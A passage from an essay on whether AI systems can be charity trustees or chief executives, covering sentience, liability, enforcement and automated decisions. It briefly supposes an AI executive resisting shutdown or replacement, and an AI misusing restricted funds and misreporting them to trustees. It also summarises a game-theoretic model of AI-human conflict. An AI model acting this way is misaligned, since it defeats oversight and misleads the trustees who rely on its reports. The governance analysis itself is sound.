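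An intentional agent is not necessarily a moral one, since a chess program has goals but cannot assess whether they are worth having. List tentatively suggests that some AI systems might one day qualify as responsible moral agents, as he believes some corporations do. Until then, he would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if someone had agreed in advance to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring AI to be "moral" would be too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality.

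The parallel between companies and AI systems can also be used to argue against both. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom List cites as opponents, deny that either robots or collectives can be morally responsible. Their position is consistent, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to exclude AI systems from trusteeship because they lack feelings, since corporations already serve as trustees.

### The bank as trustee

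Bank-owned trust companies lawfully hold charitable trusts, and can do so for generations, although a trust company cannot feel anything. If stewards have to be sentient, either the law has long been wrong about these companies, or premise 1 or 2 is false.

Two of the cases that Brown relies on concern corporate trustees. In *Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co* (1980), the trustee held nearly all the shares in a family business and did too little to find out about a speculative property development that lost a lot of money. The judge held it to a higher standard than an ordinary trustee because it professed expertise. In *Nestlé v National Westminster Bank* (1993), the bank had misunderstood its powers and failed to review the trust's investments, but the claim failed because the beneficiary could not prove a loss. Brown uses the second case to show that treating beneficiaries fairly takes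 human insight, although the trustee in that case was a bank.

Defenders of the sentience argument can reply that a bank acts through people, and that its trust officers can feel pity for a beneficiary and shame at a careless decision. Semler acknowledges that corporations have conscious members even if they have no consciousness of their own. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, goes further and asks whether groups really exist. She sets the theory of group agency against the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's evolutionary account of how individuals come to synchronise their intentions. If a bank is only people coordinating with one another, it is no exception to the rule that stewards are sentient.

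But a bank's decisions are not always those of the people in it. Suppose a committee of three at a trust company must decide whether a charitable trust should pay to repair a family's boiler. The trust's policy is to pay only if the need is real, the repair would solve the problem and no other help is available. The committee votes on each condition separately and pays if all three pass.

| | Is the need real? | Would the repair solve it? | Is other help lacking? | Should the trust pay? |
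|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee, by majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The trust pays for the boiler although all three members think it should not. Theorists of group agency have studied voting puzzles like this for decades. All three members have feelings, and each contributed a judgement, but the decision came from the voting procedure and does not express anyone's pity, conscience or considered view. If it was still proper stewardship, then a steward's decisions need not each come from feelings.

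A defender can answer that Asha, Ben and Carla understood the procedure when they agreed to it, can see the result, and can vote again if they find it absurd. This is true, but it changes their role to noticing a bad result, being able to reverse it, and answering for it if they don't.

The reply also depends on how closely sentient people must be involved in a trustee's work. If distant involvement were enough, AI systems would qualify too, since people build and install them. If a sentient person had to make every decision, a bank would fail the test whenever its software rebalanced a portfolio overnight. A workable version would fall between these, and might require that people who understand the trust's business set its direction, follow what is being done in its name and be able to change it.

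The corporate trustee therefore shows that an office-holder need not be sentient, but not that a charity could do without sentient beings altogether. Nobody has experience of a trust company with no people in it. If a bank gradually replaced all its trust officers with AI agents but kept its human directors, it would still be the lawful trustee. Many people would feel that something had gone wrong, and they would probably complain that nobody at the bank knew what was happening to the trust. That complaint is about attention and control, and it would also apply to a bank whose trust officers were sentient but negligent.

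### What sentience may stand in for

Sentience is not sufficient for stewardship. Véliz would agree, because she claims only that it is necessary. A dog can be loyal, brave and fond of a charity's beneficiaries, but nobody would let it approve their grants. A newborn baby can feel comfort and distress, but English law makes the appointment of a minor as a trustee void.

What the baby and the dog lack is the ability to answer to reasons. A steward has to notice which considerations bear on a decision, change the decision when they change, explain it to people who ask and correct it when someone shows that it was wrong. The dog cannot do this, while a trust company can, through its staff and procedures. Blame works in a similar way. Letras Libres' *¿Pueden ser responsables las máquinas?* (2023) points out that people sometimes punish animals without holding them morally responsible. A scolded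 dog may learn to leave the sofa alone, but it has not accepted that it wronged anybody. (The same article cites evidence that people tend to attribute some responsibility to autonomous robots. That tells us how people react to robots, not whether the reaction is fair.)

Perhaps sentience seems essential to stewardship because every individual who could respond to reasons has so far been sentient. Human beings have both, so nobody needed to ask which one mattered for stewardship.

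Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility requires sentience. Neil Levy argues that it depends on access consciousness, because people can deliberate only with information that is available to the whole mind. He considers the felt quality of experience unnecessary. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, disputes that view. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, hold that consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it. They note that being unaware of what one is doing usually excuses a wrong or at least mitigates it. A trustee who unknowingly signs a fraudulent payment is less to blame than one who knows it is fraudulent, because of what each was aware of rather than how they felt.

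One reason not to dismiss sentience entirely is that the ability to answer to reasons may depend on experience. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that a being could be autonomous without having any welfare, meaning that nothing could be good or bad for it. But he acknowledges that, on some plausible views, autonomy requires phenomenal consciousness. If one of those views is right, a steward would have to be conscious, though not necessarily capable of pleasure and pain.

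Second, some forms of blame seem to need a target that can care. Véliz remarks that locking a robot in a cell would be no punishment, because losing freedom hurts only a being that values it. Apology and remorse raise the same difficulty. An AI trustee could send a wronged family a well-written letter of regret, and the family could reasonably consider it worthless. A bank's letter is not worth much more unless somebody at the bank means it. This suggests that a charity needs some people who can be sorry, but it does not follow that they must make every decision.

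### Are AI systems sentient?

Premise 3 used to need little defence. Véliz wrote in 2021 that she could not prove that algorithms feel nothing, but could not prove it of rocks either, and she put the burden of proof on anyone who believed that algorithms do feel. She also suspected that sentience might require a living body, because a racing heart and sweating skin make up so much of fear or excitement.

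In 2026 the question is more open than that, mainly because scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness from which to derive a test. Some theories could count a machine as conscious. *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, a review of Levy's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that he endorses global workspace theory, which holds that a conscious state is one that the mind broadcasts to all its subsystems. An engineer could in principle build software that works this way. Theories that tie feeling to a living body would exclude any system that runs on a server. In 2023 researchers led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long turned several leading theories into a checklist. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the list. The systems they assessed are now several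 generations old.

Asking AI systems whether they are sentient does not help much. Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of descriptions of joy and pain, and then train them in how to talk about themselves. This training might lead a model to output "I am suffering" or "I feel nothing" regardless of whether it feels anything.

If a future system were sentient, the argument would no longer exclude it, but sentience alone would not make it a suitable trustee, just as it does not make the dog one. Its feelings might also be of little use. A system that felt something unpleasant when its memory filled up would be sentient, but would know no more than a moral zombie about what it is like to be cold. Sentience would also give the system interests of its own, and advocates say one of the main attractions of an AI director is that it has none. A sentient chief executive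 might, for example, prefer not to be switched off, and would then have a conflict of interest whenever the board discussed replacing it with a cheaper model. The charity would also have to consider whether it was treating the system decently.

Probably nobody will be able to tell whether an AI system is sentient. The argument would then show only that nobody knows whether stewardship can pass to AI systems. Its defenders could still argue that, as a precaution, a charity should appoint only those who are certain to be qualified. By their standard, a board that appointed a system it thought had a 10% chance of being sentient would be accepting a 90% chance that its chief executive lacked an essential qualification. The same 10% chance might be a good reason to avoid cruelty to the system. These positions are consistent because the charity's beneficiaries would bear the harm of a mistaken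 appointment, whereas the system itself would be harmed by mistaken cruelty.

This kind of caution would be hard to turn into a rule about sentience. A regulator would have to assess each model, perhaps again after every update, with no accepted method for doing so. Legislators might avoid that by declaring AI systems non-sentient, or by requiring stewards to be human, which is easy to check. If the requirement rests on answering to reasons rather than on feeling, uncertainty about sentience matters much less. A board can find out whether its members understand what an AI system is doing, can stop it, and can explain its decisions to a family that was refused help, without first settling whether the system feels anything.

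## Who answers when an AI executive does wrong?

Charity executives control money meant for others, and the law can remove them, make them repay losses and punish them. Some people object to AI executives because they think nothing should have an executive's power unless these measures can affect it. This objection does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings. A trust company would pass the test although it feels nothing, and a sentient AI system with no money of its own would fail it.

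Charitable property has often belonged to an owner that could not act for itself. Indian courts, for example, treat a Hindu temple's deity as the owner of the temple's land. In a paper in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center traces such arrangements over two millennia, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and the waqf, an Islamic endowment. She argues that in each case the non-human owner acted through human office-holders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law. AI agents, by contrast, can act but have no legal status.

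### How the public enforces a charity's duties

The people a charity serves can seldom sue its board, so public officials act for them. In the United States, this is mainly the job of state attorneys general. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission investigates, and either it or the Attorney General can go to court. The main remedies are removal from office, a ban on holding office again, repayment and personal penalties.

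New York's attorney general used several of these against the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit, and Wayne LaPierre, who ran it for three decades and charged it for private flights. In 2024 a jury found that he had breached his duties and owed the association about $4.4 million. He had already resigned, and the judge barred him from any paid position there for ten years.

Such cases are rare because there are few people to bring them. In 2016, a survey by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute counted about 355 full-time staff in all the states' charity offices. With so few staff, much of the remedies' effect has to come from deterrence.

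### What each remedy would do to an AI system

Removing an AI executive would protect the charity well, because trustees could switch the system off the same day, without a notice period or severance pay. The Charity Commission can remove trustees, officers, agents and employees, but software is legally none of these, so the Commission would probably order the trustees to stop using it. If nobody else knew how to run the charity, switching the system off would immediately disrupt its work.

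A ban on holding office keeps a wrongdoer out of every charity, but it only works if officials can recognise them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that AI systems can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and that what seems to be a single agent often consists of several instances of different models. If a regulator banned a whole model, hundreds of charities would have to stop using it even though it had caused them no trouble. If the regulator banned only one charity's version, the supplier could change a few instructions and sell it again under another name.

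Aviation safety may be a better guide to dealing with AI executives than the register of disqualified trustees. Regulators ground a type of aircraft to protect passengers on every plane with the same fault, rather than to punish. Suspending a faulty AI model could likewise prevent more harm than banning one dishonest treasurer, because it would stop every copy with the same fault.

An AI system cannot repay the people it harms, because it owns nothing. For this reason, the law professor Rhee (2024) calls AI "a dead end of liability" in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* and warns that people could use it to escape their debts.

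Personal penalties don't work any better on an AI executive. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asks what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Its developer could retrain it, which might prevent a repeat more reliably than a fine deters a person. But retraining is a repair, so somebody has to notice the fault, pay for the work and check the result. A small charity has little power to make a developer do any of that.

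Investigators also need to know why an executive acted as it did. In England, knowingly giving the Charity Commission false information is an offence, which gives a human chief executive a reason to answer truthfully. An AI system's logs may record what it did more completely than a person could remember. But if asked why it acted, the system may give a plausible reason that had no part in the decision, and no penalty would deter it.

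### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", where no human can fairly be blamed for the harm a machine causes. People usually blame a machine's maker for defects and its operator for misuse, because each could have known about the danger and prevented it. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the maker, in ways the operator does not control, so it may cause harm that no human had enough knowledge or control to prevent.

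Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers had warned that it might choose the wrong targets, and its commander never ordered the attack. In Sparrow's view, neither they nor the aircraft can be blamed, the aircraft because nobody can punish something that does not suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Other philosophers dispute his assumption that blame requires feeling, but the problem remains for any machine that has nothing to lose.

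Suppose, as a milder case, that the hardship charity's AI system starts refusing every applicant from one housing estate because a few fraudulent claims came from there. The trustees had tested the system, capped its payments and read its monthly reports, and the developer had disclosed its error rate. If a human chief executive had made the same decision, the families could have blamed her. Replacing her with an AI system removes the person who would have been most at fault, without making the trustees' own conduct any worse.

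The responsibility gap is probably narrower than it looks. Someone who keeps a tiger is responsible when it bites a neighbour, even if she could not have predicted the day. AI agents are known to invent facts and exceed their instructions, so a board that uses one can foresee the kind of harm it may do, if not the particular case. The gap remains where the board took a small, sensible risk and was unlucky, but charities run by people also have accidents for which nobody is to blame.

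The gap is wider for penalties that depend on what somebody knew. Under American tax law, if a charity overpays an insider, a manager who approved the deal can owe a tax of 10% of the excess, up to $20,000, but only if she knew the deal was improper. If an AI agent approved it and no manager reviewed it, there may be nobody to tax for the approval. The insider would still have to return the excess and pay a separate tax on it.

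### Can somebody else answer?

The simplest answer is that the board is responsible, because it chose the system. This fits with how the law treats software, as a tool. It can be harsh on trustees in England, who must generally restore trust money they spend on the wrong purpose, even if they were honest and careful, unless the Charity Commission or a court excuses them. But directors of charitable companies are usually liable only if they were at fault, and many American states protect unpaid directors from paying damages for ordinary carelessness. Volunteers who are liable may not have much money. A board can therefore explain itself and resign without the loss being repaid.

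People outside the board can be liable too. Company law in several countries treats someone as a "shadow director" if the board habitually follows their instructions. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, considers whether AI bots could be liable in this way. An AI system whose recommendations the board always followed would seem to fit the description, except that a shadow director has to be a person. Even if a claim against the system succeeded, it would have no money to pay. The rule would be more useful against a consultant who configured the system and in effect decided what it recommended.

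The developer could be held responsible instead. It knows the system best and is the only party that can retrain it, so making the developer pay would encourage it to fix faults. But the developer may never have heard of the charity, and the fault may lie in instructions that the charity's own staff wrote. Software contracts commonly limit compensation to the fees paid, and product liability law mostly covers other kinds of harm. The European Union's new rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, cover software but compensate individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data. They would not compensate a charity whose money went to the wrong purpose.

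Strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, would avoid arguments about who knew what. Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims were compensated, and insurers might refuse to cover charities that gave an AI system unlimited access to their bank accounts. This works for outsiders, such as a tenant whom the system wrongly evicts, but not when the charity is the victim. If an AI executive wastes the charity's money, making the charity strictly liable would only require it to compensate itself, so the payment has to come from the trustees, a supplier or an insurer.

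Rajagopalan tests five legal doctrines, including negligence, product liability and strict liability, against different uses of AI agents. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, each fails at some point when nobody can identify either the developer or the deployer, because there is no one to hold responsible. She would require registration, identification, verification, financial backing, traceability and a means of suspension, modelled on the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars. A registered charity with human trustees already has an identifiable deployer. Finding someone to hold responsible would be much harder at a charity whose human office-holders had all resigned.

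### The moral crumple zone

Naming a responsible human can be unfair in another way. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the human protects the machine and the company behind it.

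In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her the job of monitoring a machine that rarely required her to intervene, and people are bad at that kind of work.

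A charity could name a volunteer "trustee responsible for AI" and make her answerable for an AI system's decisions. If the system settled 400 applications a month and she had two free evenings, she could not check them properly. Her name on the policy would reassure donors and give the regulator someone to pursue. Few sensible people would accept that position while the colleagues who bought the system and the firm that sold it avoided blame.

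Defenders of human responsibility can reply that holding office has always included answering for things the officeholder did not personally control. A chief executive may resign over a fraud she knew nothing about, and many people would think better of her for it. This seems fair if she accepted the post knowingly and had the power to hire the people below her, inspect their work and stop them. Elish's objection is therefore strongest when someone is given responsibility without that power. It is a good reason to give the trustee more time, information and control, or to run fewer cases through the system, but it does not justify leaving nobody answerable.

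### Rhee's rule

In his 2024 article, Rhee argues that a sufficiently advanced AI system could be a better fiduciary than a person because it would have no greed or divided loyalties. He would let such systems manage private partnerships and limited liability companies as legal persons. But he would not let them be directors or officers of corporations, which in his view have too much influence on society to be run without human conscience. He also fears that shareholders would use the AI to avoid blame while they profited from its dubious decisions.

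Rhee's main evidence that the law depends on humans is *In re USACafes*, a 1991 Delaware case. A corporation managed a partnership and sold its assets, allegedly for too little, after the buyer had made side payments to the corporation's directors. Those directors owed duties only to their own corporation, but the court let the partners sue them personally. A court can work through any number of companies between an investor and a decision until it reaches a person. Rhee argues that with a fully autonomous AI manager, there would be no person to reach. An AI executive also differs in this way from a bank that serves as a trustee, since people run the bank.

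Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues more generally that no person should run a business firm unless they are subject to duty and accountability, and that no autonomous thing should run one if duty and accountability cannot be applied to it. He leaves open the possibility that AI systems could meet this condition. Owners could write fiduciary duties into a contract, approve certain decisions themselves, monitor the system and keep the power to remove it. The risk of having to compensate third parties would give them a reason to monitor it well.

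These safeguards depend on owners, which charities do not have. Trustees could do the same jobs, but they would not be protecting their own money. In a 2024 article, Rhee calls for-profit firms without owners irrational because nobody could claim the wealth they produced, but charities lack owners by design. He would exclude AI systems from the boards of corporations, which include most American nonprofits. He is lenient with partnerships because the people in them may arrange their own affairs by contract. Charitable trusts are not corporations either, but that reason does not extend to them because trustees arrange other people's affairs. His reasoning therefore supports a stricter rule for charities than for small businesses.

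Some of his conditions would transfer more easily. He wants AI managers to be on a federal register, with a simple rule for removing them that no contract can override. He also wants firms that use them to pay into a common fund for victims, because insurers would struggle to price such a new risk. Charities could set up a similar fund. It would work well for scattered errors, but if a model that many charities shared failed, the claims would probably empty it.

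### Giving AI systems something to lose

Because an AI system has no assets, Rhee would make the firms that use it provide the money for victims. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving the system something of its own to lose. The paper is about preventing catastrophe, rather than overseeing charity finances, and it considers future systems that are at least as capable as humans and have goals that conflict with ours.

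In their model, humans and an AI system can each attack the other or leave it alone. Peace is worth 3,000 points to each side, and mutual attack is worth 1,000. But a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Threatening the AI system with punishment doesn't deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off or reprogram it.

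Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. Humans and AI systems could then each gain a little from every trade, and over many trades these gains could exceed what either side would get by attacking the other. A system with property could also pay a fine, and a court could bar it from a line of business as it would a dishonest lawyer, which would allow small penalties for small offences. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights could help a system gather dangerous amounts of power, so they would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on a system improving its own abilities without human oversight.

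All this assumes that the system has goals for which it needs money. A fine might have no effect on an agent that did not consider its bank balance when making plans. Legal standing for AI could also put victims at risk. *Beyond Personhood* (2025) notes that it might help courts assign liability but might also shield the humans involved.

Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel propose a more concrete version, the "A-corp", in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026). Humans would own it and AI agents would run it. A public register would list the owners, and the government would issue a digital key linking the agents to the company's assets. Someone who was harmed could then find a defendant and assets to pay damages. In May 2026 Argentina's government proposed a bill to allow companies run entirely by AI agents. The companies would pay for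 harm from their own assets. Arbel and his co-authors object that the bill requires no such register or key, so a victim might be unable to prove which company's agents were responsible.

A charity could not simply become an A-corp, because it has no owners to put on the register. If a court fined an AI-run food bank £20,000, the people who needed food would bear the loss. To make the AI system bear the loss instead, the charity would have to give the system a salary or deposit of its own. The system would then have a financial interest separate from the charity's, and advocates value AI executives partly because these systems have no such interest.

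The A-corp would fit better as an outside contractor. A charity could check its capital and insurance, hire it as it might hire a management company, and sue it if things went wrong. The trustees would still have to notice the wrong and be willing to sue, and unlike a business's owners, they would not be recovering their own money.

### A restricted gift goes missing

Suppose the hardship charity is an English charitable trust, and its trustees have given an AI system a chief executive's work and control of the bank accounts. A donor gives £200,000 for families who lose their homes in floods. It is a dry year and the charity is short of cash, so the system moves £120,000 of the gift into general spending. It uses £70,000 for wages and rent and £50,000 for ordinary hardship grants. This is a breach of trust because the donor's condition binds the charity, even though the money may well have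 helped more families that year.

Human executives have done the same. Sherif Abdelhak, who ran a large Pennsylvania hospital group, used tens of millions of dollars from restricted endowments to keep it going before it went bankrupt in 1998. The state's attorney general prosecuted him, and he went to jail.

At the hardship charity, nobody has an obvious reason to complain. The staff get their wages, other families get their grants, and the families who will need the flood money do not yet know they will need it. Charities must account separately for restricted gifts, so accurate books would show the transfer. But if the AI system also writes the trustees' financial reports, it may describe the money as available cash. A finance assistant might spot the problem, or the donor might ask how many flooded families the charity had helped. Otherwise, more than a year could pass before an outside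 accountant examined the books and reported the breach to the Charity Commission, and a flood might come before then.

The trustees can sue on the charity's behalf, but they are also the most likely defendants. The Attorney General can sue them, and so can the Commission with the Attorney General's agreement. A private person needs permission to sue and a closer interest in the charity than the general public has. A flooded family might qualify, but the donor might not, even though the charity broke the condition she set.

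Assume the charity has £40,000 in unrestricted reserves, and that its contract with the AI supplier limits any compensation to a year's fees of £12,000. Insurance against dishonest staff may not pay, since the system is not on the staff and nobody was dishonest. The £120,000 could then come from these sources:

| Source | Amount | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The charity's reserves | £40,000 | Families who would have received ordinary grants |
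| The supplier, if it is liable | £12,000 | The supplier |
| The trustees, unless excused | £68,000 | The trustees or, if they are excused, families in the next flood |

The trustees may not have to pay if they acted honestly and reasonably and ought fairly to be excused. They would have a fair case if they had blocked the system's access to the flood money and a fault at the bank had let it through, but a poor one if they had given it every password and never asked about the fund.

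A human chief executive might not have had £68,000 either, so the money might have been no easier to recover from her. But she would have known that she could lose her job and career over the transfer, and prosecutors could have charged her if she had acted dishonestly. The AI system had no such reason to hesitate. The trustees could easily have made up for that by keeping the flood money in a separate account where payments needed two of their signatures.

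## Does the public have a claim to human decision-makers?

Some objections would remain even if an AI executive erred less often than a person and an insurer paid for the harm from its mistakes. Perhaps certain decisions belong to the public and only people can make them on its behalf. An applicant may deserve to be heard by a human being. A society in which AI systems run most organisations may leave people with too little power, even if each organisation performs well.

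### Acting in the public's name

A court that sends a thief to prison for two years punishes him, but neighbours who locked him in a cellar for as long, with the same food and bed, would be kidnapping him. In *Reclaiming the Public*, the legal scholars Dorfman and Harel argue from such differences that many institutions can act *for* us, but only public ones can act *in our name*. In their view, an institution can do this only if its decisions reflect citizens' own perspectives and citizens share responsibility for the results.

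People usually defend public institutions as more efficient or more loyal than the alternatives. Dorfman and Harel think both defences are fragile, because a private firm or an AI system might do better on either count. They accept that AI systems could, in principle, be subject to strict standards of loyalty and care. Better software would therefore not refute their own argument, which they first made about prisons and mercenaries. In *The Case Against Privatization*, they hold that a private guard can do exactly what the state ordered without the act becoming the state's.

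The law professor Alexander Volokh (2026), in *What’s (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, rejects the argument but sets out its steps clearly. (He is not the Volokh who wrote about compassionate judging.)

1. Some goods, such as criminal punishment, have their value only if the public itself provides them.
2. Officials act as the public only if they defer to its point of view instead of their own.
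3. The law leaves a lot of discretion, so officials cannot simply look up that point of view. They work it out together, in a shared practice that politicians can guide and change.
4. Private contractors stand outside this practice. What they provide is a different good, even if the prisoners can't tell the difference.

Alon Harel and Gadi Perl extend the argument to AI. *Introduction to the Special Issue* (Duus-Otterstrom and Herlin-Karnell, 2024) summarises their view that the agent responsible for an algorithm's decision is the algorithm, not the public. An algorithm might decide better than a judge, but it cannot adequately explain its reasons. *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (Dorfman and Harel, 2024) adds that a public decision must be transparent and open to participation and challenge, and says AI algorithms often fail these conditions for structural reasons that will not pass with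 time. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) likewise predicts that the problem will remain even if bias and opacity are cured.

The complaint that AI systems give no reasons for their decisions is weaker than it was, since current language models can generate reasons, though not always the true ones. The claim that the state is not responsible for decisions made with AI is also doubtful, because the law treats software as its user's tool. If an official uses a program to apply a fixed scale of fines, the fines are still the state's. Harel and Perl are more persuasive about a system that weighs each case itself, because then no official has weighed it.

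Volokh's main reply is that contracts can supply whatever privatisation seems to lack. A government could insist on the right to overrule a prison company at any time and end the contract without paying damages. By the same reasoning, a statute could require a public agency to publish its AI system's instructions, hear objections and let officials reverse any decision. Volokh also doubts that human officials meet the standard. A friend who studies your tastes and buys you a present has still bought it *for* you, and an official has to defer to millions of people who disagree with one another. Göran Duus-Otterström and Andrei Poama similarly argue that the case against private prisons counts just as much against public ones.

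The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli starts from the Kantian idea that people are free only if they are independent of anyone else's private will. A civil servant with wide discretion threatens that freedom, and so does a contractor. By Volokh's account, she thinks someone acts in another's name only if they:

- have valid authority to act
- act intentionally
- act for reasons that their role permits
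- stay within what they were authorised to do

In her view, private organisations tend to fail the third condition because they are free to have purposes of their own. An AI system might do better on this condition than a contractor, since it has no shareholders or creed, though its developer may have both. The second condition is harder for an AI system to meet. Philosophers of agency disagree about whether software can act intentionally, so Cordelli's account is less definite about AI systems than about prison companies.

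### Does a private charity act in anyone's name?

No electorate chose the hardship charity's trustees, and they do not claim to represent one. Dorfman and Harel themselves count nonprofits as private bodies, which exist to "vindicate certain ideals". If the human trustees never acted in the public's name, the public does not lose a representative when an AI system replaces them.

A charity's fiduciaries owe loyalty to its purposes and may have to disappoint its donors, so trustees do not act in the donors' name. Even if they did, future donors could authorise an AI executive by giving to a charity that openly had one. Taxpayers also have a stake because charities get tax relief, which is a good reason for legislators to set conditions on how charities are run. But tax relief does not make each grant a public act, just as tax relief on pensions does not make a pension fund's choice of shares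 a public act.

The argument does apply to some public-benefit organisations. Samruk-Kazyna, the Kazakh fund with an AI system on its board, manages the state's own wealth. Some private charities also have public powers. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, can ask a court to take a child into care, a power that the Children Act 1989 otherwise gives only to local authorities. The court makes the order, but starting the case is already a grave step for the family. Cordelli's view would fit this case well, because she is concerned with any power to change people's rights and duties.

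Charities that deliver public services are a difficult case. Suppose a council pays the hardship charity to distribute its crisis fund. *Against Privatization as Such* (Dorfman and Harel, 2015) argues that handing over even ordinary services erodes citizens' shared responsibility for them. On this view, the arrangement is already objectionable, whether or not the charity uses an AI system. Someone who accepts the charity's human trustees running the fund therefore needs a different reason to object to an AI system running it.

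One of Cordelli's proposals might suit charities better than her theory does. She would have public agencies share control with members of the public, who would be chosen by lot from the people a regulation affects and could veto it. A hardship charity could choose a panel from past applicants and let it veto changes to its criteria. This would give applicants more say than they have now, whether a person or an AI system drafted the changes.

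### A refused application

Leila has left a violent partner and applies to a hardship charity for £450 to buy food and beds for her two children. The charity's AI system finds £6,000 in a joint savings account and refuses her within a minute, because the limit on savings is £1,000. Her partner has changed the password, so she cannot access the money.

Leila needs the reason for the refusal, or she won't know what to dispute. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) makes this point about governments that use complex statistical methods to allocate benefits, where citizens may worry that a link is missing between the facts and the decision. It accepts that some decisions are too simple to need much explanation, such as a fine for a driver filmed running a red light. Leila also needs a reply from someone who can understand that money she can't access is no use to her, and who has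 the authority to pay.

Involving a human does not guarantee any of this. A sympathetic call handler with no power to change the result would be no help. A current AI system could probably understand Leila's explanation, and the trustees could let it reverse the refusal. It would be better for a different system or a person to review the case, since the first system might repeat its mistake.

English law guarantees applicants very little even when humans decide. In *Re Beloved Wilkes' Charity* (1851), trustees had to choose a boy to educate for the ministry, with preference for certain parishes. They chose one from elsewhere and gave no reasons. The court refused to intervene without evidence of bad faith, and trustees still generally do not have to explain how they use their discretion. A moral right to a human hearing would therefore require many human-run charities to change too.

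Data protection law gives applicants more protection against automated decisions than trust law gives them against trustees' decisions. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing emergency aid to a destitute family would probably have such an effect. The right does not apply where the automated decision is necessary for a contract, where legislation authorises it with safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Consent would be a poor basis for the hardship charity to rely on, because someone with no food is hardly free to refuse consent.

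A decision can fall under the rule on automated decisions even if a human signs it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of SCHUFA, a German agency that sold credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. An AI system's ranking could also count as an automated decision if a charity's staff nearly always follow it.

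Britain loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The tighter restriction still applies to sensitive data, including health data. If Leila's application described her injuries and the system took them into account, the charity would probably need her explicit consent or a person meaningfully involved in the decision.

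Both versions protect individuals from decisions about them, so they have little bearing on executive authority in general. An AI chief executive could set the £1,000 limit or close a women's refuge without breaching either.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that people choose a system's data, design and goals, which makes it hard to separate human decisions from machine ones. Human decision-makers can also be biased, inaccurate and unable to give the real reasons for their decisions. He suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. For Leila, that could mean a system tested on applicants with joint accounts.

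Huq is right that testing would help more applicants than an untrained human reviewer would. But nobody can test for every situation in advance, and a charity learns of the ones it missed by letting applicants object. The charity may not need a human to give them that chance.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson's *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) offers a reason to require human decision-makers. It argues that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. A juror may one day be a defendant, and she decides with that in mind. On this view, an AI system's decision lacks something even when it is correct, because the system will never flee a violent partner or need a bed for the night. But the argument applies only loosely to charities, because a wealthy trustee is also unlikely ever to need a charity's help. If reversible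 roles matter, charities should recruit trustees who have needed their help, which is a more demanding rule than requiring humans.

Hearings take time as well. Suppose the charity gets 400 applications a month, refuses 150 and allows half an hour for each conversation. Speaking to every applicant would take 200 hours, and speaking to everyone it refused would take 75. Speaking only to refused applicants who asked for a conversation would take 25 hours if a third of them did. The last option takes the least time, but the people in the worst trouble may be the least likely to ask. When courts run short of human attention, cases can pile up. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) reports backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. For Leila, even a week is a long time. The charity could let its system approve grants at once and have a person telephone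 applicants before refusing them.

### The Catholic version of the claim

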